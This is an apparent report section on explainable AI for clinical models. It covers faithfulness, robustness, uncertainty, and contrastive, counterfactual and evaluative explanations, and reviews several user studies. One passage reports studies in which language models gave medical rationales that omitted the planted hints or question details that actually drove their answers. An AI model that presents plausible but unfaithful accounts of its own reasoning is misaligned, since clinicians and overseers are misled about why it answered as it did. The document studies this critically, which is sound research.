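Presentation can have a similar effect. *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format* (2024) compared SHAP with Occlusion-1, which removes one feature at a time, among members of the public and medical students. Participants reported better understanding and more trust with Occlusion-1. But when the researchers accounted for format, the only clear advantage was for Occlusion-1 in text over SHAP in a chart, so participants may simply have preferred text to charts. A developer who saw only the overall result might have replaced SHAP when presenting its output as text would have been enough.

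### Faithful and plausible

Clinicians often judge an explanation by whether it matches what they already believe. In *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, an interview study of cardiovascular professionals, many participants liked SHAP scores because the scores agreed with clinical experience. One said the top feature, a blood marker called NT-proBNP, was what they would have guessed. Such agreement makes an explanation plausible but doesn't make it faithful to the model, because the expected feature can appear in an explanation even if the model didn't use it.

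Under the panel's definition, a "faithful" explanation matches how the system maps inputs to outputs. Rizzo, Veneri and colleagues (2025), in *Machine learning models explanations as interpretations of evidence*, use a stricter definition, under which the explanation must accurately describe the model's inner workings. An explanation can meet the first definition but not the second. The rule "the alarm sounds if lactate is high and the patient is on oxygen" reproduces every alarm of the deterioration model, so it meets the panel's definition. It fails the stricter one because it doesn't show that the model adds up points and compares the total with a threshold. The rule is probably enough for a nurse, but an engineer who wants to change the model needs to know about the points.

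Under the panel's definition, one simple way to measure faithfulness is to use the explanation in place of the model and count how often the two agree. The rule about lactate and oxygen agrees with the alarm for all patients. Suppose a developer shortens it to "the alarm sounds if lactate is high". The shorter rule wrongly predicts an alarm for patients who have high lactate but are not on oxygen. With the frequencies assumed earlier (a tenth of patients with high lactate and a fifth on oxygen, independently), these are 8% of all patients, so the rule still agrees with the model 92% of the time, but it is wrong about four out of five patients with high lactate.

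Average agreement can be even more misleading when alarms are rare. The alarm sounds for only 2% of these patients, so the explanation "the alarm never sounds" agrees with the model 98% of the time, more often than the lactate rule does. Developers who report average agreement should therefore also report agreement among the patients who set off the alarm, which is 0% for this explanation.

Another method is to change one piece of information at a time and check whether the output responds as the explanation implies. *Walk the Talk?* (2025) applies this to large language models, which can write out reasons for their answers. A second language model rewrites each question with one piece of information missing, and the researchers measure how much the answers change. They also count how often the original explanations present that piece of information as a reason. The faithfulness score is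 the correlation between the two:

faithfulness = correlation (effect of each piece of information on the answers, how often the explanations cite it)

A score of 1 means the explanations put the most weight on whatever influenced the answers most, and a score near 0 means what they cite is unrelated to what influenced the answers. Each question contains only a few pieces of information, so a statistical model pools results across questions.

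One of the questions, from a medical licensing exam, describes a 19-year-old woman who collapses at cheerleading practice. Her blood pressure and pulse are low. In the emergency department she is alert and oriented, insists that she is fat, and refuses fluids and meals. The question asks for the best long-term management. The table shows how three pieces of information figured in the answers of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024.

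| Information in the question | Effect of removing it on the answers | Share of explanations citing it |
|---|---|---|
| Mental state on arrival | 0.32 | 0% |
| Vital signs on arrival | 0.07 | 100% |
| Refusal of further treatment | 0.10 | 96% |

The patient's mental state had the largest effect of anything in the question, but no explanation cited it. The explanations cited vital signs and a refusal of treatment, which are sensible things for a doctor to mention, so a reader would have had no reason to suspect an omission. The explanations were plausible but unfaithful, with a faithfulness score of −0.27, although the uncertainty interval ran from −0.75 to 0.22.

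### The reasons that language models write

SHAP scores are calculated from the model, whereas a language model's written rationale is more text from the same model and is not guaranteed to match the process that produced the answer. Across 30 exam questions, *Walk the Talk?* found faithfulness scores of 0.50 for GPT-3.5, 0.34 for GPT-4o and 0.30 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The intervals were wide and overlapped, so the ranking is not reliable, but no score was close to 1.

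*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) tested three newer models (ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro). Each model answered 100 exam questions and listed up to five reasoning steps, each with a quotation from the question. The researchers then blacked out one quotation at a time and asked the question again. The answer changed only about 10% of the time.

They also calculated that deletions rescued wrong answers at a higher rate than they damaged right ones, and took this as further evidence that the stated steps were not the real reasons. This is weaker evidence than it seems. ChatGPT got 92 of the 100 questions right, so its rescue rate is based on just eight. Average accuracy also fell slightly for all three models after the deletions, which suggests the stated steps helped a little overall.

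In *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026) ran a similar test on six other models with 150 questions. Each model listed five clinical concepts as the basis for its answer, and the researchers deleted them from the question one at a time. About 23% of the deletions changed the answer. One question described a newborn with a small jaw, a cleft palate and a heart defect. GPT-4o mini cited both the facial features and the heart defect, but only deleting the heart defect changed its answer.

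A feature can influence a model even when removing it alone doesn't change the output, so these results don't show that 77% or 90% of the stated reasons are false. If the alarm threshold were lowered from 30% to 15% for the ward patient with all three features and a risk of 62%, removing any one feature would still leave a risk of at least 18%, and the alarm would still sound. By this test none of the features mattered, even though the risk without any of them would be 2%. The same can happen with an exam question that contains several clues to the same diagnosis. Afolabi and colleagues acknowledge that, for this reason, deleting single steps gives a lower bound on their influence.

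The test can also err in the other direction. Bolla and colleagues found that deletions changed the answer more often when the original answer was wrong (40%) than when it was right (21%), and suggest that models reach many correct answers through shortcuts and justify them afterwards. But a model that is nearly undecided between two options is more likely to be wrong, and may also switch after almost any edit. In the newborn case, two of the three concepts that passed the test were DiGeorge syndrome and hypoparathyroidism. Both are diagnoses, and the researchers' summary of the case does not list them as findings, so it is unclear what the deletion removed. A better test would also measure how often the answer changes when the researchers delete something the model did not cite, or delete nothing, and compare the results.

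Afolabi and colleagues' experiment with hints avoids most of these problems because the researchers introduced the influence themselves, by adding to each question a sentence that said a particular wrong option was correct. ChatGPT chose that option 74% of the time, Claude 80% and Gemini 85%, and accuracy fell by 65 to 74 percentage points. Explanations from ChatGPT and Gemini almost never mentioned the hint. Claude's mentioned it in 51% of cases, but Claude still followed the hint. An explanation that gives medical reasons for an answer but omits the hint that changed it is clearly unfaithful.

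Planted hints are unusual in practice, but a referral letter that suggests the wrong diagnosis could have a similar effect. A doctor might then take the model's explanation as independent support for the letter.

Researchers can also edit a model's written reasoning and check whether the answer changes to match. *Position, Not Provenance* (2026) points out that medical models that read both images and text tend to follow any text they receive. A matching change in the answer therefore doesn't prove that the model normally relies on its own reasoning.

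Checking that an explanation is medically correct is also not enough to show that it is true to the model. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) notes that a model's answer can be complete and correct even though the stated reasoning did not produce it. It calls faithfulness the clearest gap in current evaluations of clinical reasoning. Afolabi and colleagues' deletion test covered only multiple-choice questions, as the paper observes, and doctors and patients rarely ask questions in that form.

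### When the model is unstable

Bolla and colleagues asked each model the same question ten times and measured how similar its explanations were, on a scale where 1 means identical. A version of DeepSeek-R1 had the least stable explanations, at 0.66, but the highest share of cited concepts that mattered in the deletion test, at 33%. MiniMax-M2.5 was more stable, at 0.88, but only 13% of the concepts it cited mattered. These results are a reason not to treat stability as a substitute for faithfulness, even though stable explanations can look more trustworthy. Given the flaws in the deletion test, the results don't show that unstable explanations are more faithful.

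The panel defines "robust", a desirable attribute, more narrowly than the word suggests. The definition covers only small input changes that leave the model's output unchanged. If one extra breath a minute moves a patient's predicted risk from 20% to 60%, the explanation may change too without being less robust. This removes the most obvious conflict between robustness and faithfulness to an unstable model.

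Faithfulness and robustness still conflict when a small change in the input leaves the output the same but changes how the model reaches it. Suppose a model made of decision trees uses lactate for patients who breathe more than 24 times a minute and blood pressure for everyone else. A patient with high lactate and low blood pressure has a predicted risk of 40% under either branch. When the patient's breathing rate goes from 24 to 25, the risk stays at 40%, but the reason changes from blood pressure to lactate. A faithful explanation has to change too, so it can't be robust in this case.

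Faithfulness should take priority in this case. A clinician would want to know that a difference of one breath a minute determines which measurement the model ignores, and a smoother explanation would hide this.

However, the explanation method may be unstable even if the model is not. Some methods estimate their scores from random samples, so they can produce different scores for the same patient and the same model. At least one set of scores must then be inaccurate, and making the method more stable would also make it more faithful. A developer who sees an explanation change unexpectedly should therefore find out whether the model or the method is responsible. Testing for robustness helps prompt that check, but robustness has little value alone, since an explanation that always reads "this patient is seriously ill" is perfectly robust.

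### How certain the prediction is, and how certain the explanation

The panel defined "communicates uncertainty" as referring to uncertainty about the prediction. A risk of 62% already expresses uncertainty about what will happen to the patient, but it doesn't show the doctor how much data supports the figure. If 8 of 13 similar patients deteriorated, the 95% Wilson interval for the true risk runs from 36% to 82%, whereas if 620 of 1,000 did, it runs from 59% to 65%.

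Brankovic and colleagues distinguish between the certainty of a prediction and the certainty of an explanation, a distinction that matters even for the small deterioration model. Suppose the hospital retrains it on new records, and the weight for lactate falls from 2 to 1.5 while the weight for oxygen rises from 1.5 to 2. The patient with all three features still has a risk of 62%, and the alarm still sounds for the same combinations of features. But the largest contribution now comes from oxygen instead of lactate.

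This could easily happen on a real ward, where very sick patients tend to have both features. The records are then good evidence of the features' combined weight but much poorer evidence of how to divide it between them. The old and new explanations are each faithful to their own model, but a clinician who saw only one might give far too much importance to which feature ranked first.

*Clinical and Behavioral Determinants of Type 2 Diabetes Remission After Bariatric Surgery* describes this risk in a model built from a small group of patients at one center, and warns that the SHAP rankings may be sensitive to which patients were in the sample. Five clinicians rated the explanations on seven questions, and their highest average rating, 4.60, was for how well the main features fitted clinical experience. That makes the ranking plausible, but it doesn't show that another group of patients would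 produce the same ranking.

### Objective and transparent explanations

By the panel's definition, an "objective" explanation leaves users little room for subjective interpretation. Rizzo and colleagues treat an explanation as evidence from the model combined with the meaning a person gives it. For the ward patient, "fast breathing: +0.8" is correct evidence, but nurses may give it the wrong meaning. One may think that the breathing set off the alarm, and another that slowing the breathing would make the patient safer. "Compared with an average ward patient, fast breathing raised the estimated log-odds by 0.8" leaves less room for error but is harder to understand.

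An explanation can be objective in this sense and still mislead everyone. If the nurses on a ward all believe a high score identifies a cause of the illness, they will all misinterpret it in the same way.

Objectivity should not remove clinical judgment either. In the cachexia interviews, the nuclear medicine specialists could draw on knowledge that the oncologists lacked. A good explanation should prevent both groups from misunderstanding what a score means, but they may still reasonably disagree about whether to believe the alert.

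The panel rated "transparent" as only desirable, but it is hard to achieve. An explanation must be both faithful and comprehensible to help users follow a system's logic or notice a mistake in it, and even then it may not succeed. A statement that high lactate raised one patient's risk can be clear and true but reveal very little about the rest of the model. The user also needs enough knowledge to recognize a mistake. Even if the scores in the cachexia study were faithful, ten of the clinicians could not have used them to decide whether the alert was valid.

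### When clarity and faithfulness conflict

A complex model can be hard to describe both clearly and faithfully. eCARTv5, the ward deterioration score described earlier, uses 97 features. A complete list of contributions for one patient would have 97 entries, and a table of the interactions between each pair of features would have 4,656. Both would be too long to use at the bedside. Showing only the top five contributions would be much clearer, but it would leave out 92 features and all the interactions.

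*On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* collects arguments on both sides of this problem. Critics say that turning a model with millions of parameters into something a person can understand inevitably leaves something out. Defenders reply that science does this all the time. The ideal gas law, for example, ignores the size of molecules and the forces between them, yet it helps people understand how gases behave.

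The analogy is fair, but it works partly because physicists know when the gas law fails, such as at very high pressure. Short explanations of clinical models rarely include such limits. The rule about lactate and oxygen explains the deterioration alarm well as long as nobody uses it to judge how high the risk is, and one more sentence could make that clear. For a model with 97 features, working out where a simple explanation stops being accurate may be much harder.

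Afolabi and colleagues found a related conflict when five physicians and ten laypeople rated answers to health questions that patients had posted online. The ChatGPT answers that physicians considered more accurate and complete tended to be harder for laypeople to understand. The physicians' ratings concerned medical content, not how faithfully the answers described the model, but a developer writing for patients will probably face the same pressure to leave things out.

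A simpler explanation is not always more convincing. For *Clinicians' Voice*, Röber, Goedhart and Birbil (2024) interviewed 11 clinicians in the Netherlands and concluded that feature scores, often praised for being simple, may be hard to believe for that reason. A clinician could reasonably doubt that five bars on a chart can account for a patient's condition.

Developers can avoid some of the conflict by claiming less. For example, "These five features raised the predicted risk most" can be both short and true, while "The risk is high because of these five features" is about as short but will often be false.

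## Contrastive, counterfactual and evaluative explanations

The panel classed contrastive, counterfactual and evaluative explanations as desirable. The three are easy to confuse because each involves an alternative to the model's actual output. A contrastive explanation answers "why P rather than Q?", and a counterfactual explanation answers "what would happen if?". An evaluative explanation gives evidence for and against each option the user is considering.

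### Why this rather than that

In "Contrastive Explanation" (1990), Peter Lipton called the event to be explained the "fact" and the alternative the "foil". He argued that explaining why P happened rather than Q means finding a cause of P that has no counterpart in the case of Q. A cause that both cases share may be important, but it doesn't explain why P happened rather than Q.

Doctors reason this way in differential diagnosis, when they work out which of several conditions best explains a patient's symptoms. Suppose a model scores two possible diagnoses for a breathless patient by adding up points.

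| Finding | Points for pneumonia | Points for heart failure | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breathlessness | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Fever | 1.5 | 0 | +1.5 |
| Swollen ankles | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Total | 3.5 | 3 | +0.5 |

The model favors pneumonia, and a feature attribution for pneumonia would put breathlessness at the top. A doctor who was expecting heart failure would learn nothing from that, since breathlessness fits both diagnoses equally well. The contrastive answer is the fever, which outweighed the swollen ankles. For any model that adds up points in this way,

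contribution to choosing P over Q = points for P − points for Q

In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024) explain a system's recommendation by contrasting it with the option the user has in mind. In their example, a system recommends medication A to a clinician who is thinking of medication B. A list of A's merits would leave the clinician wondering what was wrong with B. A contrastive explanation could grant that B takes less time but point out that A is less likely to interact with the patient's other drugs.

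The invented deterioration alarm either sounds or doesn't, so the natural foil is another patient. The alarm sounded for a patient who breathes fast, is on oxygen and has high lactate, and whose risk is 62%. Compared with a patient who also breathes fast and is on oxygen but has normal lactate (18%), it sounded because of the lactate. Compared with a patient who breathes fast and has high lactate but is not on oxygen (27%), it sounded because of the oxygen. Both answers are correct, but a nurse who gets one without knowing the comparison behind it could easily mistake it for the full explanation.

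An explanation of why the alarm sounds for one patient and not another should include only the differences that account for that contrast. A patient whose only feature is high lactate has a risk of 12%, while ours also has fast breathing and is on oxygen. If the first patient were also on oxygen, the risk would be 38% and the alarm would sound. If they had fast breathing instead, the risk would be 27% and the alarm would not sound. Only the oxygen explains the contrast, and finding this out required a counterfactual question about what the model would do with a slightly different patient.

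### What would have to change

A contrastive explanation gives a difference between the fact and the foil, such as "This patient's lactate is high and that patient's is normal." A counterfactual explanation gives a change and its result, such as "With normal lactate, this patient's estimated risk would have been 18%."

Buçinca and colleagues note that people often confuse contrastive and counterfactual explanations, and that the difference is less clear when a model has only two possible outputs. It is clearer when there are several. For example, "Why drug A rather than drug B?" is about the patient as they are, while "What would make the system recommend drug B?" is about a patient who is different in some way. *Explanation Ontology in Action* (2020) describes a prototype decision support system that offers contrastive explanations to help clinicians choose between drugs, and counterfactual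 ones when they modify a patient factor on the treatment planning screen.

When the user chooses the change, a counterfactual only requires running the model again. When the user wants to know which change would be enough, a program has to search for it. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell popularized this kind of search in 2017. If x is the patient's actual data, the program looks for an altered version x′ that is as close to x as possible and still changes the output:

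minimize distance(x, x′), subject to model(x′) = the other output

The deterioration alarm's other output is silence, and the simplest measure of distance is the number of features changed. As in the earlier example, removing either oxygen or high lactate silences the alarm but slowing the breathing doesn't, so the search ends in a tie between oxygen and lactate.

Distance is harder to define for measured quantities. It isn't obvious whether a small fall in lactate is a bigger change than a drop of five breaths a minute. Wachter and colleagues therefore scaled each change by how much the feature usually varies. A different scale could produce a different counterfactual for the same patient and model, and the user would probably never know that the developer had made a choice.

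Researchers judge counterfactuals by several criteria. A counterfactual is valid if the model gives the other output for the altered patient data. Slower breathing alone fails this test. A counterfactual is sparse if it changes few values. Normal lactate together with slower breathing would lower the predicted risk to 8% and silence the alarm, but normal lactate alone is sparser. The altered data should also describe a patient who could exist, which rules out, for example, a diastolic blood pressure above the systolic one. Researchers usually call this criterion plausibility, but "realism" is a better word here because an explanation can convince its user without being realistic.

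Removing the oxygen meets all of these criteria, since many patients who breathe fast and have high lactate are not on oxygen. This counterfactual still can't guide treatment, because the oxygen isn't making the patient ill.

### Necessary features and sufficient ones

A counterfactual may also omit information that an attribution or a rule would show. Mothilal, Tan and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations*, distinguish necessary features from sufficient ones. A feature is necessary if changing it alone would change the output, and sufficient if keeping it fixed preserves the output whatever values the other features take. Counterfactual methods search for necessary features, while attribution methods, according to the paper, are closer to measuring sufficiency.

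For the patient with all three features, high lactate and being on oxygen are each necessary for the alarm. Neither is sufficient alone. High lactate, for example, sets off the alarm in only two of the four possible combinations of the other two features. Together they are sufficient, so the rule "high lactate and on oxygen" describes the alarm completely. A nurse who saw only the two counterfactuals would know how the alarm could have stayed silent, but not that the patient's breathing was irrelevant to it.

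The methods can disagree badly on real data. Mothilal and colleagues tested SHAP and LIME (an attribution method that fits a simple linear model around one prediction) on income and credit data, and found that the top-ranked features were often neither necessary nor sufficient for the model's prediction. They then studied a model with more than 200 features that predicts hospital admission. SHAP ranked demographic features first, LIME ranked the patient's main complaint first, and a counterfactual-based method ranked triage measurements first. The SHAP ranking might alarm an engineer checking the model for bias, while either of the other rankings might reassure them.

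### Valid counterfactuals and realistic ones

Realistic counterfactuals are harder to produce when the data are richer. A 12-lead electrocardiogram (ECG) records the heart's electrical activity as a long series of values, and a program can often change a classifier's diagnosis by adjusting some of them to give a trace that no heart would produce. Mozolewski, Bayrak and colleagues (2025), in *From Prototypes to Sparse ECG Explanations*, tried to avoid this by using real recordings to alter the patient's trace. Their program selects typical ECGs for each diagnosis and aligns their heartbeats with the patient's before making the changes.

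The counterfactuals were valid 81.3% of the time overall, but validity was 98.9% for heart attacks and only 13.2% for hypertrophy, a thickening of the heart muscle. Borrowing from real patients should make the traces more realistic, but a high validity score doesn't confirm that, because validity depends on the classifier, which might accept a trace that a cardiologist would reject. Three cardiology experts gave encouraging early feedback on the displays' readability, clarity and amount of information, but these qualities don't show whether a heart could produce the trace.

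The altered traces differed from the originals over 78% of the signal. Mozolewski and colleagues call them sparse, and they are sparser than a complete replacement, but a cardiologist would still have trouble telling which part of such a large change mattered. Realism and readability may conflict, because copying more of a real recording should keep the trace realistic but makes the explanation harder to read.

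Few researchers check their explanations with doctors. Mozolewski and colleagues cite a review of 213 studies of explainable AI in cardiology, which found that 43% of the studies did not validate their explanations at all and only 11% involved clinical experts.

A counterfactual can be informative because it needs many steps. *Counterfactual Explanations via Locally-guided Sequential Algorithmic Recourse* (2023) uses a model that predicts whether patients are ready to leave intensive care, and finds a sequence of changes to a patient's measurements that would reverse the prediction. In one case, clinicians had kept a patient whom the model classified as ready. Reversing the prediction took many steps, which means the patient's measurements were far from the model's decision boundary. The clinicians probably disagreed with the model because they knew something relevant that was missing from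 its data. This is more useful to a reviewer than any single step in the sequence.

### What clinicians made of three kinds of explanation

Clinicians have often been unenthusiastic about counterfactuals. According to Mozolewski and colleagues' summary of the Dutch interviews by Röber and colleagues, some clinicians objected that a counterfactual describes a hypothetical patient instead of the one in front of them. *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians* (Brown, Oguss and colleagues, 2026) compared counterfactuals directly with attributions and rules. Its 39 participants, slightly more than half of them nurses and the rest physicians, came from two US academic health systems.

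The model was a relative of eCARTv5, the ward deterioration score described earlier, but used a neural network and 55 features recorded over time. Brown and colleagues made five synthetic patients by slightly altering real high-risk records, and explained the prediction for each in three ways:

- The attribution scored every measurement by how much it moved the prediction away from that of a typical patient.
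- The counterfactual replaced as few of the patient's features as possible with those of other patients until the risk fell out of the top 5%.
- The rule gave a set of conditions that would keep the patient in the top 5% almost regardless of the other features.

Participants first ranked the five features they thought best indicated the patient's high risk. They then saw the explanations one at a time, in random order, and could revise their ranking after each. They also rated their agreement with statements about the explanation on a scale from −2 to +2. The table shows the averages across the five cases and the comments participants wrote at the end.

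| | Attribution | Counterfactual | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| It increased my trust in the predictions | 0.54 | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| It increased my understanding of the model | 0.74 | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| I understood the explanation | 0.88 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| Features ranked differently after seeing it | 0.81 | 0.54 | 0.68 |
| Positive / negative comments | 15 / 5 | 4 / 15 | 5 / 12 |

Attribution came first on every measure. The differences in ratings and rankings were all statistically significant after adjustment for factors such as presentation order, but they were small. Attribution's adjusted advantage in trust over counterfactuals was 0.17 on a scale four points wide. When participants rated each type in general after the last case, attribution still had the highest averages, but the differences in trust and understanding were no longer significant. Only its advantage in self-reported influence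 remained significant (0.59, against 0.21 for counterfactuals and 0.23 for rules).

Two aspects of the study design probably favored attribution. Participants had to rank features by importance, and an attribution is more or less such a ranking, so it is the easiest explanation to copy from. The attribution displays also included the five features with the largest scores plus any others in the patient's counterfactual or rule, so they covered at least as many features as either alternative.

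Counterfactuals were also of little use in this task, because nobody had asked how the patient would have to differ to fall out of the top 5%. That sort of question might be much more natural for a clinician deciding whether a patient is well enough to leave intensive care.

Participants' final preferences fit this reading. Of the 39 participants, 18 wanted to see several types of explanation together. Of those 18, 15 included counterfactuals, 15 included attributions and 13 included rules. The support for counterfactuals is surprising, since 15 of the 23 written comments on them were negative. Perhaps clinicians who dislike a counterfactual as the only explanation still want one as a supplement.

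Physicians' average rating of the importance of explanations also rose, from 1.50 before the study to 1.89 after it, while nurses' rating stayed at 1.0. Brown and colleagues suggest that nurses follow set protocols more often, so an explanation is less likely to change what they do next.

The model predicted high risk for all five patients, and the study did not test whether participants could spot a wrong prediction. The results are good evidence about what clinicians like and find clear, but they don't show whether greater trust was a good thing.

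### Counterfactuals when the model is wrong

Lee and Chew (2023), in *Understanding the Effect of Counterfactual Explanations on Trust and Reliance on AI*, did test wrong outputs. Seven therapists and ten laypeople watched videos of stroke survivors lifting a hand to the mouth as if to drink. They scored the quality of the movement, saw the model's score with an explanation, and then gave a final score. In one condition the explanation showed the three most important features according to SHAP, and the other added counterfactuals, such as how much smaller the elbow's range of movement would have to be for the model to give a lower score.

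Lee and Chew report that counterfactuals reduced over-reliance by 21%. That figure matches the net gain in correct decisions, which was 29 out of 136. The separate counts for the model's right and wrong outputs are more revealing. They can be converted into rates because each participant saw five wrong outputs and three right ones in each condition.

| | Wrong outputs: fewer followed with counterfactuals | Right outputs: fewer followed with counterfactuals |
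|---|---|---|
| Therapists | 11 of 35 (31%) | 6 of 21 (29%) |
| Laypeople | 28 of 50 (56%) | 4 of 30 (13%) |

The laypeople became much more selective. The therapists followed both wrong and right outputs less often, by nearly the same proportion. So the counterfactuals seem to have made the therapists more skeptical in general instead of helping them tell right outputs from wrong ones.

General skepticism helps when a model is wrong in five of eight cases. If it were right in 90 of 100 cases and the therapists' rates stayed the same, they would follow about 3 fewer wrong outputs and about 26 fewer right ones. These rates are very uncertain because they come from only seven therapists, and people might well behave differently with a better model. Even so, the headline figure can't be applied to a model that is usually right.

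Participants' trust fell too, from 74 out of 100 with features alone to 45 with counterfactuals added. Lee and Chew point out that the lower figure was closer to the model's accuracy in the study, 37.5%. The average decision time rose from 57 to 75 seconds. Some of the effect may have come from having more to read, because the counterfactuals added text and no group received an equal amount of other text.

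Counterfactuals can also increase people's reliance on a system. *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) compared counterfactuals that give a single value with ones that give an interval. For our ward patient, these would be "if lactate had been 1.8" and "if lactate had been anywhere below 2". Only the interval version significantly increased reliance compared with no explanation, and the effect disappeared when people could not see key features. An interval contains more information about the model, so some extra reliance may be reasonable.

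### Learning from a contrast

Buçinca and colleagues tested whether contrastive explanations help people get better at the task themselves. Their 628 participants were members of the public who chose the best of seven exercises for fictional people. They made five choices without help, then 14 with an AI system (except one group, which had no AI), then five more without help.

The foil came from a second model, trained on other laypeople's choices. One fictional person, Natalie, is 62 and wants to build muscle and become more flexible. The system suggested pilates, while the second model predicted that most people would pick resistance training. The contrastive explanation was that pilates does more for flexibility, although resistance training may build more muscle. The ordinary, one-sided explanation listed everything in favor of pilates, including that it suits people who like exercising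 indoors in a group.

After adjustment for starting level, people who had seen contrastive explanations got 47% of the final unaided choices right, compared with 39% for those who had seen one-sided explanations and 32% for those who had never had AI help. People whose contrastive explanations used a randomly chosen foil got 41% right, so choosing a foil that people had in mind may have helped, although that difference was not quite significant.

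However, the contrastive explanations did not improve the decisions people made while using the system. Accuracy was 56%, against 58% with one-sided explanations, and both groups followed 58% of wrong suggestions. Buçinca and colleagues offer a good explanation. Whenever the system's suggestion was wrong, the foil was even worse, so the contrastive explanation prompted people to compare two bad options and choose the better one.

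A contrast between two diagnoses could mislead a clinician because it doesn't show that either is correct. If a patient has a pulmonary embolism, a good account of why pneumonia is more likely than heart failure could make pneumonia look like the correct diagnosis.

Laypeople's choices about exercise are quite different from medical decisions, and the study measured learning only minutes later. The result still suggests a use that the panel's definition doesn't mention. A hospital that trains junior doctors might want contrastive explanations to help them learn, even if the explanations don't improve their immediate decisions.

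### Evidence for and against each option

A contrastive explanation starts from the system's recommendation and gives reasons to prefer it to the alternative. In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, Miller (2023) objects that this is a form of persuasion. He helped popularize contrastive explanations but now proposes "evaluative AI", in which the system usually makes no recommendation. It helps users narrow down the options, then gives evidence for and against any option they want to examine, regardless of how likely the system rates it.

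Miller's example is a tool for diagnosing skin lesions. It highlights the three of seven possible diagnoses that are reasonably likely, without ranking them. A doctor who selects basal cell carcinoma sees that the lesion's location, color, scarring and occasional bleeding support that diagnosis, while its asymmetry, itchiness and recent change of color count against it. The doctor can then see the evidence for and against melanoma. A tool that recommended a diagnosis would have shown only the evidence supporting it.

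In Miller's approach, the doctor uses evidence from the model to try to explain the patient's symptoms, whereas usually the doctor is trying to explain the model's output.

Miller cites a study of anesthesiology residents that gives one reason to want the evidence against an option. Residents who fixed on their first idea did poorly, but those who kept an open mind about every possibility did not do much better. Residents who settled on a diagnosis early and then looked for evidence that it was wrong made the best decisions.

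One way to calculate the evidence is the weight of evidence, which *Visual Evaluative AI* (2024) uses in a tool for skin cancer images:

weight of evidence = log (probability of the finding with the diagnosis / probability of the finding without it)

Suppose 30% of lesions of one type itch, compared with 60% of all other lesions. Itching then has a weight of log(0.3/0.6), or about −0.7, so it counts against that diagnosis. A finding equally common in both groups has a weight of zero.

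For a model that produces only a single risk, evaluative support is close to an attribution split into two columns, evidence for and evidence against. For the ward patient who breathes fast and has high lactate but is not on oxygen, lactate (1.8) and breathing (0.8) are evidence for deterioration compared with the average patient, and the absence of oxygen (−0.3) is evidence against it. An evaluative display would show these scores but not the predicted risk of 27%. The doctor would have to weigh the evidence, but might also notice something that the model has no data on, such as that the patient should have been on oxygen an hour ago.

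### Tests of evaluative support

Miller asked the audience at a talk whether they would prefer a friend who announces an answer and defends it or one who gives feedback on their ideas. Only three of more than a hundred people chose the first, but people may behave differently when they have to come up with the ideas themselves.

Kornowicz (2024), in *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework*, asked 375 laypeople in Germany to estimate the probability that each of four people earned more than the median income, given 20 facts about them. The evidence was SHAP scores sorted into two columns, with a written version underneath. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the estimates and the true outcomes, so lower is better. Answering 50% every time scores 0.25.

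| Support | Brier score | Seconds per decision |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.200 | 41 |
| Recommendation only | 0.173 | 41 |
| Evidence only, always visible | 0.185 | 56 |
| Recommendation and evidence | 0.201 | 57 |
| Evaluative: evidence behind two buttons | 0.230 | 52 |

The evaluative group had the worst average score, but the differences between groups were not statistically significant. The safest reading is that evaluative support took extra time and brought no detectable benefit. Only 57 of the 91 people in that group opened the evidence in every round, even though there were just four rounds and good estimates earned them money.

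An earlier experiment by Le and colleagues, which Kornowicz describes, found that evaluative support did improve decisions, without slowing them down. Its participants classified house prices, and some of the evidence was on the screen from the start. If showing evidence from the start explains the different result, the lesson would be to show it without waiting for a request, which gives up part of the control that Miller wanted users to have. But the tasks also differed in other ways, and neither involved experts making decisions with a patient's health at stake, the kind of decision Miller had in mind.

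Later work is more encouraging but tests less of the proposal. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) kept the system's recommendations and added arguments against them only when users reported high trust, using a threshold of 8 out of 10. This reduced over-reliance and raised accuracy in almost all settings. The result supports the idea that evidence against an option is useful, especially to someone who has stopped looking for it, but it doesn't support withholding the recommendation.

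*Intelligent Reasoning Cues* (2026) studied clinicians as they thought aloud while using several kinds of AI information about patients. Some resisted the idea, but many others used the information to interpret measurements, judge the patient's overall state, and form and evaluate treatment plans, which is close to the process Miller describes. Thinking aloud is a good way to find out how people use a tool, but it can't show whether their plans were better.

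Effort remains the main obstacle. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025), a clinical case study that uses Miller's framework, acknowledges that weighing evidence is more work and that people may prefer a simple recommendation. Miller recommends the approach only for infrequent decisions with fairly high stakes, where there is time to explore. It therefore suits a difficult diagnosis in an outpatient clinic much better than a ward alarm that goes off many times a night.

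### What "not feasible" means for each

A single importance rating for any of these attributes averages over very different questions. A nurse checking whether someone mistyped a lactate value doesn't need a contrastive, counterfactual or evaluative explanation. A doctor deciding between two diagnoses needs a contrastive one, while a doctor who doesn't yet favor any diagnosis would be better off with evidence on each.

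The panel's objection about feasibility also applies differently to each. Contrastive explanations of a model's output are rarely hard to calculate, but it is hard to find out which foil the user has in mind. Asking the user has a drawback. When Buçinca and colleagues had participants choose first and then explained why the system's choice was better, participants felt less competent and less in control. They suggest using the established guideline as the foil where there is one, and cite earlier research in which clinicians said they wanted to know why a system departed from the standard of care. Using guidelines this way already seems feasible for many clinical models.

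A developer can produce counterfactuals about the output of any model that can be run twice, whether or not the model is causal. Realistic counterfactuals are harder to produce, as the ECG results show. The objection is strongest when users take the counterfactual to be about the patient. *Counterfactuals and Causability in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Chou, Moreira and colleagues, 2021) reviewed the algorithms that work with any model and concluded that these algorithms have no basis in a formal theory of causation, so the changes they suggest may reflect mere correlations.

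The problem is most serious for evaluative explanations, although the participants' complaint was not about them. The panel's definition includes explaining the trade-offs between options. A classifier that scores seven skin diagnoses can supply evidence about each. But if the options are treatments, the evidence has to include what each treatment would do to this patient, and a model that only predicts deterioration cannot supply that.

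## Selected, time-aware and interactive explanations

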